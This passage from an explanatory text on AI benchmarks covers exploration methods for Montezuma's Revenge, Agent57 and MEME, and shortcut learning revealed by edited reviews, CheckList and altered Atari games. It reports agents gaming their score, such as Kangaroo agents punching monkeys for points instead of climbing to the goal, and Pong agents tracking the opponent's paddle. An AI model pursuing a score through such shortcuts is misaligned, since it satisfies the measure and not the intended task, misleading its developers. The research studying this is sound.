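Several groups tried giving the agent extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The simplest way to measure familiarity is to count visits, but Atari screens seldom repeat exactly, so nearly every count would be zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, estimated a count instead. Their program learns a model that gives each screen a probability. If ρ is the probability of the current screen, and ρ′ is its probability after the model has trained on that screen once more, the estimated count is

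N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the model gives a screen a probability of 1/100 and raises it to 2/101 after one more look. The formula gives a count of 1. A screen that goes from 50/100 to 51/101 gets a count of 50, because one more look changes its probability by only 1%. A screen that the agent has never seen can also get a high count if it resembles familiar ones. The agent then receives

bonus = 0.05 / √(N + 0.01)

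This is 0.5 for a completely new screen, about 0.05 when the count is 1, and 0.005 when it is 100. Under DQN's clipped rewards, any gain in points is worth 1.

Within 50 million frames, an agent with this bonus learned to travel reliably through 15 of the 24 rooms. One run consistently scored 6,600 points, although Burda and colleagues list the method's average as 3,700. When Bellemare and colleagues added the bonus to a different learning algorithm, the number of games in which it made little or no progress fell from 15 to 10 out of 60.

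Burda and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, replaced the count with a prediction error. They gave one network random weights and never trained it, so it turns every screen into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce these numbers for the screens the agent visits. Its error becomes small on familiar screens and stays large on unfamiliar ones, so the error can serve as the novelty bonus.

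An older approach rewarded the agent when it failed to predict the next screen. Some events stay unpredictable however often the agent sees them, so it could collect rewards forever by watching static on a television. Sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's last move, create the same problem in Atari. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with this kind of bonus went back and forth between two rooms because it couldn't predict which side of the border it would end up on, and it averaged only 400 points. When the agent instead predicts the output of a fixed random network, the right answer for a given screen is always the same, so chance events don't keep producing rewards.

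Burda and colleagues reported an average of 8,152 points with sticky actions after almost two billion frames. The same learning algorithm without the bonus averaged 2,497, and the average human score was 4,753. In a longer experiment, one run visited all 24 rooms, passed the first level once and reached 17,500.

Passing that level requires planning that the bonus did little to encourage. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens any one door and then disappears. The player needs two keys for the last two doors, so must leave two easier doors shut even though opening them would earn points immediately. The agent did this only rarely and by chance. In Pitfall, the agent's average score was −3.

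### Demonstrations and Go-Explore

Other researchers trained agents on recordings of human play. A blog post by Irpan (2018) describes a method by Tim Salimans and Richard Chen of OpenAI that works through a recording backwards. The agent starts close to a reward. Once it reaches the reward often enough, the starting point moves a little earlier in the recording, and this repeats until the agent starts from the beginning. According to Burda and colleagues, several methods based on demonstrations matched or beat human experts at Montezuma's Revenge. None of them used sticky actions, so the agents could have partly memorised the moves.

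In November 2018, Uber's AI lab announced much higher scores without human recordings. Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, blamed the failures of novelty bonuses on a problem they call detachment. An agent may explore half of one area, wander into another, and never return to finish the first, because the way back is no longer new and earns no bonus. Go-Explore avoids this by keeping an archive of situations it has reached:

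1. Choose a situation from the archive and return to it by reloading the emulator's saved state.
2. Take random actions from there, without using a neural network.
3. Add any new situations to the archive, with the moves that led to them. If a new route to an old situation scores higher, replace the old route.

The program decides which screens count as the same situation by shrinking each one to an 11-by-8 greyscale image with eight shades. This phase found 37 rooms on average, compared with 22 for the best earlier method.

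This phase produces a list of moves that works only if the game unfolds in exactly the same way again, like the sequences the Brute replayed. A second phase therefore uses Salimans and Chen's method to train a network on several such lists, with a random wait at the start of each game. These networks averaged 35,410 points, slightly more than the 34,900 that Lehman and colleagues give for human experts.

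A second version defined situations by the character's position, room, level and number of keys held, which simple code read from the screen. It averaged 469,209, and some of its networks passed two million. The full paper, *Go-Explore* (2019), reported 666,474 for this version. In Pitfall, Go-Explore averaged over 21,000 with similar game knowledge but found no rewards without it.

Irpan disputed the claim that Go-Explore had solved Montezuma's Revenge. He considered its use of game knowledge a minor issue. He was more concerned that the announcement compared Go-Explore's scores, from games where the only randomness was a random wait at the start, to earlier scores from games with sticky actions, though he thought the team could fix this by retraining. His main objection was that both phases of training need a game that can return to any earlier state. Irpan argued that some benchmarks,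 such as chess, are challenges that researchers may solve by any means, but most reinforcement-learning benchmarks are stand-ins for other problems. If a method relies on a feature that those problems lack, its score is weak evidence of how well it would do on them.

He also doubted that a solution found without randomness could always be made robust afterwards. Suppose an archer can aim at a tiny bullseye worth 100 points or a wide one worth 50. Without wind the tiny one is the better choice, but in strong wind it may be impossible to hit, and practising the same shot won't help.

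Lehman and colleagues replied to this kind of criticism in the announcement itself. They pointed out that researchers already train many robots in simulators, and that nearly all simulators can save and reload their state. Researchers can therefore find a solution in the simulator first and make it robust later. Lehman and colleagues also planned a version that learns to return to a situation instead of reloading it.

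*First return, then explore* (2020) largely settled the complaint about testing. Its networks played with sticky actions and, with game knowledge, averaged 1,731,645, above the human world record. The method's exploration phase also found routes with superhuman scores in all 55 games the team tried. Irpan's objection to reloading still applies, since most tasks outside a simulator offer no saved states. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) also call Go-Explore's way of shrinking the screen "highly specific to Atari".

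| Player | Average score in Montezuma's Revenge | Reloads saved states in training | Uses game knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 2015 | 0 | No | No |
| Estimated counts, 2016 | 3,700 | No | No |
| Random network distillation, 2018 | 8,152 | No | No |
| Go-Explore, 2018 | 35,410 | Yes | No |
| Go-Explore, 2018 | 469,209 | Yes | Yes |
| Go-Explore, 2020 | 1,731,645 | Yes | Yes |
| Agent57, 2020 | 9,352 | No | No |
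| Human tester | 4,753 | | |
| Human experts | 34,900 | | |

### How Agent57 works

Agent57's score in Montezuma's Revenge is far lower than Go-Explore's, but DeepMind wanted a single algorithm, with the same settings throughout, that would beat the human tester in all 57 games. R2D2 had done so in 52 games, and MuZero, which learns to predict the results of its moves and plans ahead, in 51. An exploration agent called Never Give Up also reached 51, but it failed at some games that R2D2 and MuZero played well. In Surround, for example, R2D2 played perfectly while Never Give Up did about as well as random play.

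Agent57 is an improved version of Never Give Up and uses the same novelty reward, which combines two measures. One compares the current screen with a memory of the current game, and starts afresh with each new game. The other is the prediction error from random network distillation, which fades over the whole of training. The reward is

novelty = e × min(max(α, 1), 5)

where e is the novelty within the current game and α is the novelty over all of training. A room that the agent knows well from earlier games still earns a reward when the agent first enters it in a new game, and a room that is new to it altogether can earn up to five times as much. To calculate e, the agent compares only features related to what it can control. Otherwise it could collect novelty by standing still in a busy street and watching the traffic.

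The agent learns 32 policies, or ways of playing, each of which maximises its own mix of rewards:

total reward = game reward + β × novelty

The weight β ranges from 0, for a policy trained only to score points, to 0.3, for the policy that explores most. Each policy also has its own discount γ, from 0.99 to 0.9999, with the lowest values for the policies that explore most. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away, or about seven seconds of play, loses about 63% of its value. With γ at 0.9999, the same loss takes 10,000 steps, or about 11 minutes.

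Never Give Up used all its policies equally often. Agent57 chooses among them with a bandit algorithm, named after the one-armed bandits of casinos, where a gambler has to find the machine that pays best. For each policy, the algorithm calculates

index = average recent game score + 1/√(recent games played with it)

and usually picks the highest. If one policy has averaged 5.0 points over 25 games and another 4.8 over four, their indexes are 5.2 and 5.3. The second policy gets the next game, because four games are weak evidence that it is worse. Only recent games count, since a policy that is useless early in training may be the best one later. While collecting training data, the agent also picks a policy at random half the time. In Skiing, the bandit soon settled on a long horizon. In Gravitar, it favoured exploration at first and later switched to policies that pursued points.

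DeepMind also split the network in two, with one part estimating future points and the other future novelty. The researchers tested this in a small simulated room where the game ends when the agent picks up a coin. The best way to score points is to go straight to the coin, while the best way to find novelty is to avoid it and explore the room. As the weight on novelty rose, Never Give Up's single network increasingly failed to learn the direct route, but the split network was affected much less.

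The bandit contributed more to the final result than one might expect from the attention that exploration received. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues added it to a version of R2D2 with no novelty reward, where the bandit chose only among horizons. This simpler agent beat the tester in 54 games, all except Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye.

Agent57 beat the human tester in all 57 games, which also settled a forecast that AI researchers had made in a survey. DeepMind did not use sticky actions, and the Go-Explore team objected that Agent57 had reached the milestone under easier, mostly deterministic conditions. DeepMind also trained Agent57 separately on each game, which produced 57 networks rather than one that could play them all. MIT Technology Review noted at the time that people often miss this.

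### How the choice of summary changes the winner

DeepMind's own results show how much an agent's ranking depends on the method used to summarise its 57 scores. All figures except the number of games are human-normalised. The capped mean counts any score above 100% as 100%, so an agent can't offset a failure in one game with a very high score in another.

| Summary | Agent57 | MuZero | R2D2 with bandit | Never Give Up |
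|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766% | 5,662% | 5,462% | 3,422% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,382% | 2,358% | 1,360% |
| 10th percentile | 184% | 76% | 117% | 108% |
| 5th percentile | 116.67% | 0.03% | 93.25% | 64.10% |
| Capped mean | 100% | 90% | 97% | 95% |
| Games above the tester | 57 | 51 | 54 | 51 |

MuZero ranks first on the mean and the median, and last or joint last on every other measure. Half of its lead over Agent57 in the mean comes from one game, Beam Rider, where it scored 27,469% against Agent57's 1,812%. Agent57's mean also depends heavily on one game, James Bond, where its score of about 49,600% contributes 870 of the mean's 4,766 points.

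With 57 games, the 5th percentile is close to the fourth-lowest score. MuZero's fourth-lowest score was in Venture, where it averaged 0.4 points and the tester averaged 1,187.5. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge and did worse than random play in Solaris and Skiing. Agent57's fourth-lowest score was in Pong, where it averaged 20.67 out of a possible 21. That was only 117% on the normalised scale because the tester was also good at Pong.

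The median does not show how badly an agent does on its worst games. DeepMind's announcement illustrates this with two imaginary agents and 20 tasks. One scores 500% on eight tasks, 200% on four and 0% on the other eight, for a mean of 240% and a median of 200%. The other scores 150% on every task, so its mean and median are both lower, although it never fails a task.

MuZero plays a typical Atari game better than Agent57 does. DeepMind naturally preferred the measures on which Agent57 wins, but those measures fit the benchmark's original aim of testing general competence.

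### The last game and its cost

Skiing was the last game in which Agent57 passed the tester. Scores are negative because they depend on the time taken to get down the slope, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate. The agent receives this score only at the end of the run, so it gets no immediate sign that it has missed a gate. Random play scores −17,098.1, the tester scored −4,336.9 and Agent57 scored −4,202.6:

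(−4,202.6 + 17,098.1) / (−4,336.9 + 17,098.1) = 12,895.5 / 12,761.2 ≈ 101%

The best possible score, −3,272, would be only 108%, so Agent57 could not have won by much. But it led by only 134 points, and DeepMind gives the variation in its score as ±608, so a repeat of the experiment could easily have ended with 56 games instead of 57.

Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to pass the human tester in all 57 games. At 60 frames per second, that is about 41 years of continuous play, compared with the tester's two hours of practice. DeepMind could collect so much experience only because the agent played 256 copies of each game in parallel. Agent57 had already passed the tester in 51 games after five billion frames, or about two and a half years of play.

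The cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and colleagues had already criticised DQN in 2016 for learning slowly. DQN played each game for 38 days, about 460 times as long as the human tester practised, and still did badly in games like Frostbite. Lake and his colleagues argued that people learn quickly because they already understand a lot about objects, causes and goals, and that a system without such knowledge learns differently even when its final score is similar.

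The comparison is a little unfair, because the tester had spent years learning what keys, doors and ladders are for before playing the game, while the agent started from random weights. Slow learning is still a problem, because an agent can easily get 41 years of experience in a simulator but not on a robot or in a hospital.

### Learning from less experience

DeepMind's next agent, MEME, beat the tester in all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. Agent57 needed 200 times as many frames. The median reduction for a single game was 35-fold, ranging from 9-fold in Road Runner to 721-fold in Skiing.

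Much of the gain came from using each experience more fully. Agent57 trained only the policy that had played a given game, while MEME trained the whole family on it. MEME also computed its targets with the current network instead of a target network like DQN's, because that outdated copy delays the spread of new information. It skipped an update if an estimate already differed a lot from the old copy's and the update would widen the gap. Of all the changes that Kapturowski and colleagues tested, removing this one hurt performance the most.

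MEME's developers report similar results with sticky actions. But they tuned its settings on eight games that included Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Solaris and Skiing, so the hardest games could not serve as the test on unfamiliar games that the ALE's designers had proposed. MEME also trained separately on each game, and 75 days is still about 900 times as long as the tester practised.

The Atari 100k test fixes the amount of experience instead of the target score. An agent gets 100,000 steps, or 400,000 frames, just under two hours of play. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) describes the test's 26 games as not requiring advanced exploration or memory. Kapturowski and colleagues consider this a weakness, because allowing so little experience encourages researchers to concentrate on easy games. A good result on Atari 100k therefore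 doesn't show that an agent could learn Montezuma's Revenge in two hours.

Researchers have tried two main approaches to the Atari 100k test. EfficientZero, a 2021 descendant of MuZero, learns a model of the game and uses it to plan, so it needs less real play. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), from 2023, does no planning. It has about 39 million weights, more than 20 times as many as DQN, and trains on each experience many more times. It periodically resets some of the weights to keep such a large network from overfitting to so little data. Feigenbaum and colleagues describe BBF's published results on the test as superhuman.

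In their own tests, published in November 2026, BBF scored 84% of the human level with fewer training updates than its best published version used. Making its network about five times larger lowered the score to 72%. Training five networks of the original size and averaging their estimates raised it to 96% but took eight times as much computation. These figures average the middle half of all results, leaving out the best and worst quarters.

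Results for individual games vary much more. *NASDAQ* (June 2026), a paper on another learning algorithm, includes Atari 100k scores for Alien, Amidar, Assault, Asterix, Bank Heist, Battle Zone, Boxing, Breakout and Chopper Command. Measured against the human scores in the Agent57 paper, the algorithm reached 624% in Boxing, 87% in Assault and 53% in Breakout, but less than 15% in the other six. Of these nine games, DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of the game, also beat the human score only in Boxing.

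## Edited reviews and altered games as tests of what was learned

The benchmark tests described so far closely resembled what the systems had trained on, so a system could score highly by using a shortcut, a cue that gives right answers on the benchmark without requiring the skill it is meant to test. For example, if most of the horror films in a collection got bad reviews, a classifier can gain accuracy by treating the word "horror" as a sign of a negative review.

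From about 2018, researchers in both fields checked whether systems relied on shortcuts by making small changes to the test that people handle easily. A system that has learned the skill should keep its score, while one that relies on a cue should lose points when the change removes the cue or makes it misleading.

### Reviews that change their verdict

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton hired online workers to rewrite about 2,500 IMDb reviews so that negative ones became positive and positive ones negative. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. They spent about five minutes on each revision and earned 65 cents for it.

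Workers could often reverse a review's sentiment by editing a few words. One worker turned "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" into "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Another put quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" to make the praise sarcastic.

The researchers trained five kinds of classifier on 1,707 original reviews and tested them on 488 others, both as first written and as revised. They then retrained the classifiers on the originals and their revisions together. ELMo, listed in the table, is a pretrained language model that supplies word vectors.

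| Classifier | Original reviews | Revised reviews | Revised reviews, after training on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 74.9% | 47.3% | 91.2% |
| Support vector machine | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.3% |
| Two-way LSTM | 79.3% | 55.7% | 92.0% |
| LSTM with ELMo | 81.9% | 66.7% | 92.0% |
| BERT | 87.4% | 82.2% | 95.1% |

The support vector machine, the best method in Pang and colleagues' 2002 experiments, did no better than guessing on the revised reviews. Training on more original reviews did not solve the problem. Naive Bayes trained on 19,000 of them scored 84.3% on originals and only 42.8% on revisions. A score below 50% means that it assigned the original label more often than the new one, because the words the workers had left unchanged outweighed the ones they had changed.

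Some of those words have little to do with opinion. The support vector machine had learned to associate "romantic", "life" and "lives" with good reviews, and "horror", "script" and "minutes" with bad ones. The workers had no reason to edit such words, so each appears about equally often in positive and negative reviews in the combined training set and no longer helps predict the label.

In another experiment, Kaushik and colleagues took the training reviews, deleted the passages that workers had edited, and trained classifiers on the remaining text, which could fit either a positive or a negative review. Three of the classifiers still labelled 58% to 60% of intact test reviews correctly. BERT scored 49%, so it apparently learned nothing useful from the remaining text.

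BERT also lost only about five points on the revised reviews, or 25 reviews out of 488. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that pretraining may have helped, since a link between horror and bad reviews may not hold across the books and Wikipedia articles BERT was pretrained on. It was hard to tell from the original scores how much each classifier would lose. The LSTM with ELMo led the support vector machine by two points on the original reviews and by almost 16 on the revised ones. However, only the support vector machine and the two-way LSTM, which were less than a point apart on the original reviews, swapped places in the ranking of the five classifiers.

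Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had language researchers rewrite the same 488 test reviews. They call the slightly altered versions of a test example a contrast set, and built such sets for ten datasets, nine of them outside sentiment analysis. In one review, a viewer who was "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick by the end" became "extremely amused" and "quite happy". The researchers wrote their edits without checking them against a model, whereas people design many adversarial examples to fool a particular system without changing the right answer.

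BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original reviews to 84.2% on the rewritten ones. To check that the rewritten reviews were not harder, team members who had not written them labelled at least 100 pairs. They labelled 94.3% of the originals and 93.9% of the rewritten reviews correctly.

BERT labelled both versions correctly in 77.8% of pairs. Allowing for rounding, this is the lowest figure possible given its accuracies on the two versions (93.8 + 84.2 − 100 = 78.0), so BERT almost never got both wrong. The two versions have opposite correct labels, so when BERT got exactly one right, it had given both the same label. This happened in more than a fifth of the pairs.

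### Negation, names and typing errors

A rewritten review changes several things at once, which makes it hard to tell what confused the classifier. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested one ability at a time with a method called CheckList, which they adapted from software engineering. It has three kinds of test:

- Simple sentences with an obvious answer. A template with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing can produce hundreds of sentences like "I didn't love the food."
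- Irrelevant changes, such as a different place name in a tweet about an airline. The system fails if its answer changes and its estimated probability moves by more than 0.1.
- Changes with a known direction. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

They tested the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019. They also tested BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, which scored 92.7% and 94.8% on SST-2 after being fine-tuned on it. The table gives failure rates.

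| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 74.0% | 30.2% |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
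| Different place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Different person's name | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Random web address or username added | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 11.4% | 7.4% |

BERT's accuracy on SST-2 did not reveal its difficulty with negation. About 18% of the benchmark's tuning sentences contain a negation, and BERT labelled 91.5% of those correctly. Film reviewers who write "not" probably tend to include other clues to their verdict in the same sentence, and the templates remove those clues. BERT and RoBERTa were only about two points apart on SST-2, but 78 points apart on sentences with the negation at the end.

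These failure rates don't measure how often the services misclassify ordinary text, because Ribeiro and colleagues chose to present tests with high failure rates, and some tests used wording that customers rarely write, such as a comment on a pilot's performance "given it's a Tuesday". Tests that require a neutral answer were also unfair to BERT and RoBERTa because SST-2 has no neutral class, which is why BERT failed 94.6% of sentences like "The company is Australian."

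The failures still mattered to these systems' developers. Microsoft's team already had tests for negation and years of customer complaints to learn from. In a five-hour session with Ribeiro and colleagues, the team wrote about 30 new tests, ran about 20 of them and found many bugs it had not known about.

### The modes that came with the cartridge

Many Atari games include extra modes and difficulty settings, which the original designers added to keep players interested. The ALE began to support them in 2018, with 414 variants of 48 games. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) used some of these variants to test whether an agent trained on the standard version of a game could play a slightly different one.

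DQN agents trained for 50 million frames on the standard version of four games and were then tested on other modes without further training. For comparison, new agents trained from scratch on each mode. All scores are averages over five runs.

| Game and mode | Standard game | Changed mode, trained on the standard game | Changed mode, trained on that mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, some cars speed up and slow down | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 |
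| Freeway, more and faster traffic, with buses | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Breakout, bricks mostly invisible | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders, shields move sideways | 699 | 259 | 754 |
| H.E.R.O., starts at level 5 | 9,034 | 82 | 1,425 |

The clearest case is Space Invaders. An agent trained on the standard game lost almost two thirds of its score when the shields moved. The moving-shields mode is no harder to learn, since an agent trained on it scored slightly more than the standard agent did in the standard game. The H.E.R.O. result is less informative because level 5 is harder than level 1.

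While the agent trained on the standard version of Freeway, Farebrother and colleagues also tested it on the other modes at regular intervals. In the modes with faster traffic, its score rose at first and then fell. The agent was improving at the standard game by learning details that did not apply elsewhere, which researchers call overfitting. Two common remedies, randomly switching off units during training and penalising large weights, raised the score in the Freeway mode with varying speeds from 15.8 to 20.6, but lowered the score in Breakout with invisible bricks from 43.4 to 31.0.

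Some of what the agents learned carried over to a new mode of the same game. A network trained with these remedies on standard Freeway and then for another 50 million frames on the mode with buses reached 25.4 points, compared with 7.5 for an agent trained for 100 million frames on that mode alone.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Farebrother's experiments show that DQN had learned something too specific, but they don't show what it was. In Pong, researchers eventually identified the cue as the opponent's paddle. The computer opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball with a small delay, so the heights of the paddle and the ball have a correlation above 99%. An agent can therefore return the ball by watching the paddle instead of the ball.

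Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that their Pong agent compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The ball flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable cue. They noticed this because they had built agents, called SCoBots, whose decisions people can read. A SCoBot starts from a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, computes relations such as the distance between two objects, and chooses a move with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions.

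The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing as usual. Both SCoBots and ordinary deep networks, all trained on the normal game, dropped to the level of random play. The deep networks' drop was surprising. Researchers commonly inspect such networks with importance maps, which mark the parts of the screen that affect the agent's choice. These maps had highlighted both paddles and the ball, so an observer would have concluded that the agent was tracking the right objects.

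Hiding an object also produces images the network has never seen, which alone might disrupt its play. A second version of the game avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but freezing it after it returns the ball. Every object looks normal, and only the link between paddle and ball is gone. In later tests of this version, DQN's score fell from 19 to −15, on a scale from −21 (a total defeat) to 21 (a perfect win).

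To remove the shortcut from SCoBots, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained the agents again. The new agents could play both the normal game and the version with the invisible opponent. The earlier agents had also had the information needed to play well, but the score did not reward using it over the shortcut.

### Making games easier

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of test to many games. They argued that a lower score on a harder version proves little, because people also do worse on harder games. Their software, HackAtari, therefore mostly makes games easier or changes details that should not matter.

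The source code of the games is not public, so HackAtari changes the console's memory while a game is running. To create the motionless Pong opponent, the researchers found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the value shows that the ball is heading for the agent, the program overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value, so the paddle stays where it is. Other variations stop the cars in Freeway, remove the monkeys and coconuts from Kangaroo, line up the ice floes in Frostbite, or move the shields in Space Invaders by one or three pixels.

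HackAtari has more than 224 variations of 33 games. Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames with sticky actions, so memorised sequences of moves can't explain their scores. The table shows each score before and after the change. MDQN and i-DQN are later variants of DQN. PPO and IMPALA instead learn the probability of choosing each move directly.

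| Game and change | DQN | MDQN | i-DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 20 → −16 | 19 → −18 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing, agent's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 95 → −2 | 96 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 284 → 15 | 259 → 8 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Frostbite, floes lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 8,349 → 28 | 6,198 → 0 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
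| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 6,183 → 820 | 3,225 → 1,037 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,588 → 81 | 14,269 → 15 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

DQN's score rose from about 59,000 to 235,000 when the flying enemies in Star Gunner were made to stand still, but every algorithm did worse on average across the full set of variations.

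The rows of the table support different conclusions. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey at the top of the screen, but punching monkeys earns more points, and Delfosse and colleagues had found that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Without the monkeys, they lost this source of points. The agents had learned to maximise the score, as their designers asked, and probably never learned the way up. The colour changes raise another problem because agents of this kind usually receive greyscale images. A new colour reaches them only as a new brightness, which may make a figure harder for them to pick out than for a person. Such explanations are less plausible for Space Invaders, where shifting the shields by three pixels hardly changes the game but reduced DQN's score by almost nine tenths.

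IMPALA was the main exception among the deep networks. It started so far ahead that its average over the changed games stayed above the professional human tester's level, even though its score dropped by more than half on 10 of the 15 games used in the human study. In Space Invaders it lost more than a quarter of its points and still had about five times the tester's 2015 score. When all the cars in Freeway were stopped, IMPALA's score rose from 33 to 35, while MDQN's fell from 34 to less than one. IMPALA had a more complex network than the others and collected its experience differently, but the experiments don't separate the effects of the two.

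The agents' ranking was also less stable than that of the sentiment classifiers in Kaushik's experiment. IMPALA scored less than half as much as DQN in normal Pong, but it was the only deep agent with a positive score against the motionless opponent.

SCoBots lost the least, about 20% overall. They had a large advantage because they receive the names and positions of objects rather than having to learn to recognise them from pixels, so a change of colour hardly affects them. Other object-based agents also did well with new colours but lost many points when the rules or movements changed.

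### How people did on the changed games

Blüml and colleagues recruited 128 people aged 18 to 73 through an online platform (another passage of the paper gives 134). The researchers chose not to recruit professional players. Each person was given one of 15 games, practiced the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for 15 minutes, and then played a changed version for 15 minutes.

People improved on 13 of the 15 games, 11 of them by a lot. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where police cars constantly chase the player in the changed version, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was new. Even there, they lost less than the deep agents did.

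The study probably exaggerates the gap between people and agents. The researchers picked variations on which most agents had already failed and on which they expected people to do well. The human players all tried the changed version last, after about half an hour of practice, and no comparison group kept playing the original, so some of their improvement may be ordinary learning. With only eight or nine people per game, small differences mean little. But these weaknesses can't explain the whole contrast, because people got better at the changed version of Pong while agents went from winning easily to losing badly.

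### Whether the comparison is fair

One objection to the changed tests is that nobody trained these systems for them. An agent that has never faced a motionless opponent couldn't have learned how to play one. The new results also don't invalidate the original scores. BERT's 93.8% is still a good estimate of its accuracy on ordinary IMDb reviews, and DQN still beats the standard Pong opponent. A website that only needs to sort IMDb reviews loses nothing if its classifier uses "horror" as a clue.

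People had no training for the changed tests either, which is a good reply to anyone who takes a human-level score as evidence of a human-like skill. A person who can return the ball in Pong can do so whether or not the opponent moves. If the agent can't, it and the person used different abilities to get similar scores.

The reply is weaker as a criticism of the learning algorithms. People had years of relevant experience, as in the comparison of learning speeds. The same algorithms also often did well once the shortcut no longer worked on the training data. BERT trained on 19,000 original reviews scored 88.3% on the revised ones. Adding 1,707 revised reviews to its training data raised this to 93.9%, and its accuracy on original reviews stayed at 93.2%.

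An edited test can also have shortcuts of its own. A support vector machine trained only on revised reviews scored 91.2% on other revised reviews but 58.3% on originals. BERT could tell originals from revisions 77.3% of the time, so the workers' edits had a recognisable style. Kaushik and colleagues tested their classifiers on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, which provide better evidence that shortcuts do practical harm because neither the original reviewers nor the workers wrote them. In 14 of 15 comparisons, a classifier trained on a mixture of original and revised film reviews beat the same classifier trained on an equal number of originals. The accuracy of Naive Bayes on Amazon reviews, for example, rose from 66.9% to 82.6%.

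Keeping a high score on a changed test is weaker evidence of what a system learned than losing it. Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", because no set of edits can cover every way an example might differ. IMPALA's 6 points against the motionless Pong opponent show that it did not depend entirely on the opponent's paddle. An agent that follows the ball could get this score, but so could one that relies on some other cue the change left in place.

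## Forecasts of AI progress made from Atari scores

By 2016, many research groups were measuring Atari performance in roughly the same way and the scores kept rising, a combination rare in AI. In April of that year Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, plotted the best mean and median human-normalised scores published so far and drew a straight line and an exponential curve through each series. He assumed that later scores would fall between the line and the curve, and in May he forecast a best median of 190% to 250% by the end of the year.

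In January 2017, Brundage judged that this forecast had been about right, since two new DeepMind papers had landed near the bottom and the top of his range. However, *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) puts the best median of 2016 at only about 150% for a system with the same settings in every game. The best median for a system with settings tuned for each game was about 250%. By those figures, the forecast came true only if tuned systems count.

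### The forecasts for 2017

Brundage then extended the lines on his graph by another year and gave an 80% chance that, at the end of 2017, the best median score by a system without game-by-game tuning would be between 300% and 500%. In the same post he made forecasts about other parts of AI. The table lists the eleven that he resolved and counted a year later, with the squared errors that go into his overall score.

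| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score between 300% and 500% | 80% | True | 0.04 |
| Best median Atari score between 400% and 500% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| Best mean Atari score between 1,500% and 4,000% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| An agent matches a 2016 agent's Atari score with 5% of the data | 70% | True | 0.09 |
| Superhuman scores in Labyrinth, DeepMind's 3D test environment | 60% | True | 0.16 |
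| No human beats the Go program AlphaGo in a match | 90% | True | 0.01 |
| No human-level AI | 95% | True | 0.0025 |
| Superhuman score in Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| Impressive transfer learning | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| Speech recognition essentially solved | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| A top-three program in the yearly StarCraft contest uses deep learning | 60% | False | 0.36 |

The outcome of both median forecasts depended on one system, Ape-X, which scored 434%. Many copies of the Ape-X agent play at once and send their most useful experiences to a central learner. This takes a great deal of computing power. Among systems with resources comparable to those of the 2016 papers, the highest median Brundage could find was Rainbow's 223%, well short of 300%.

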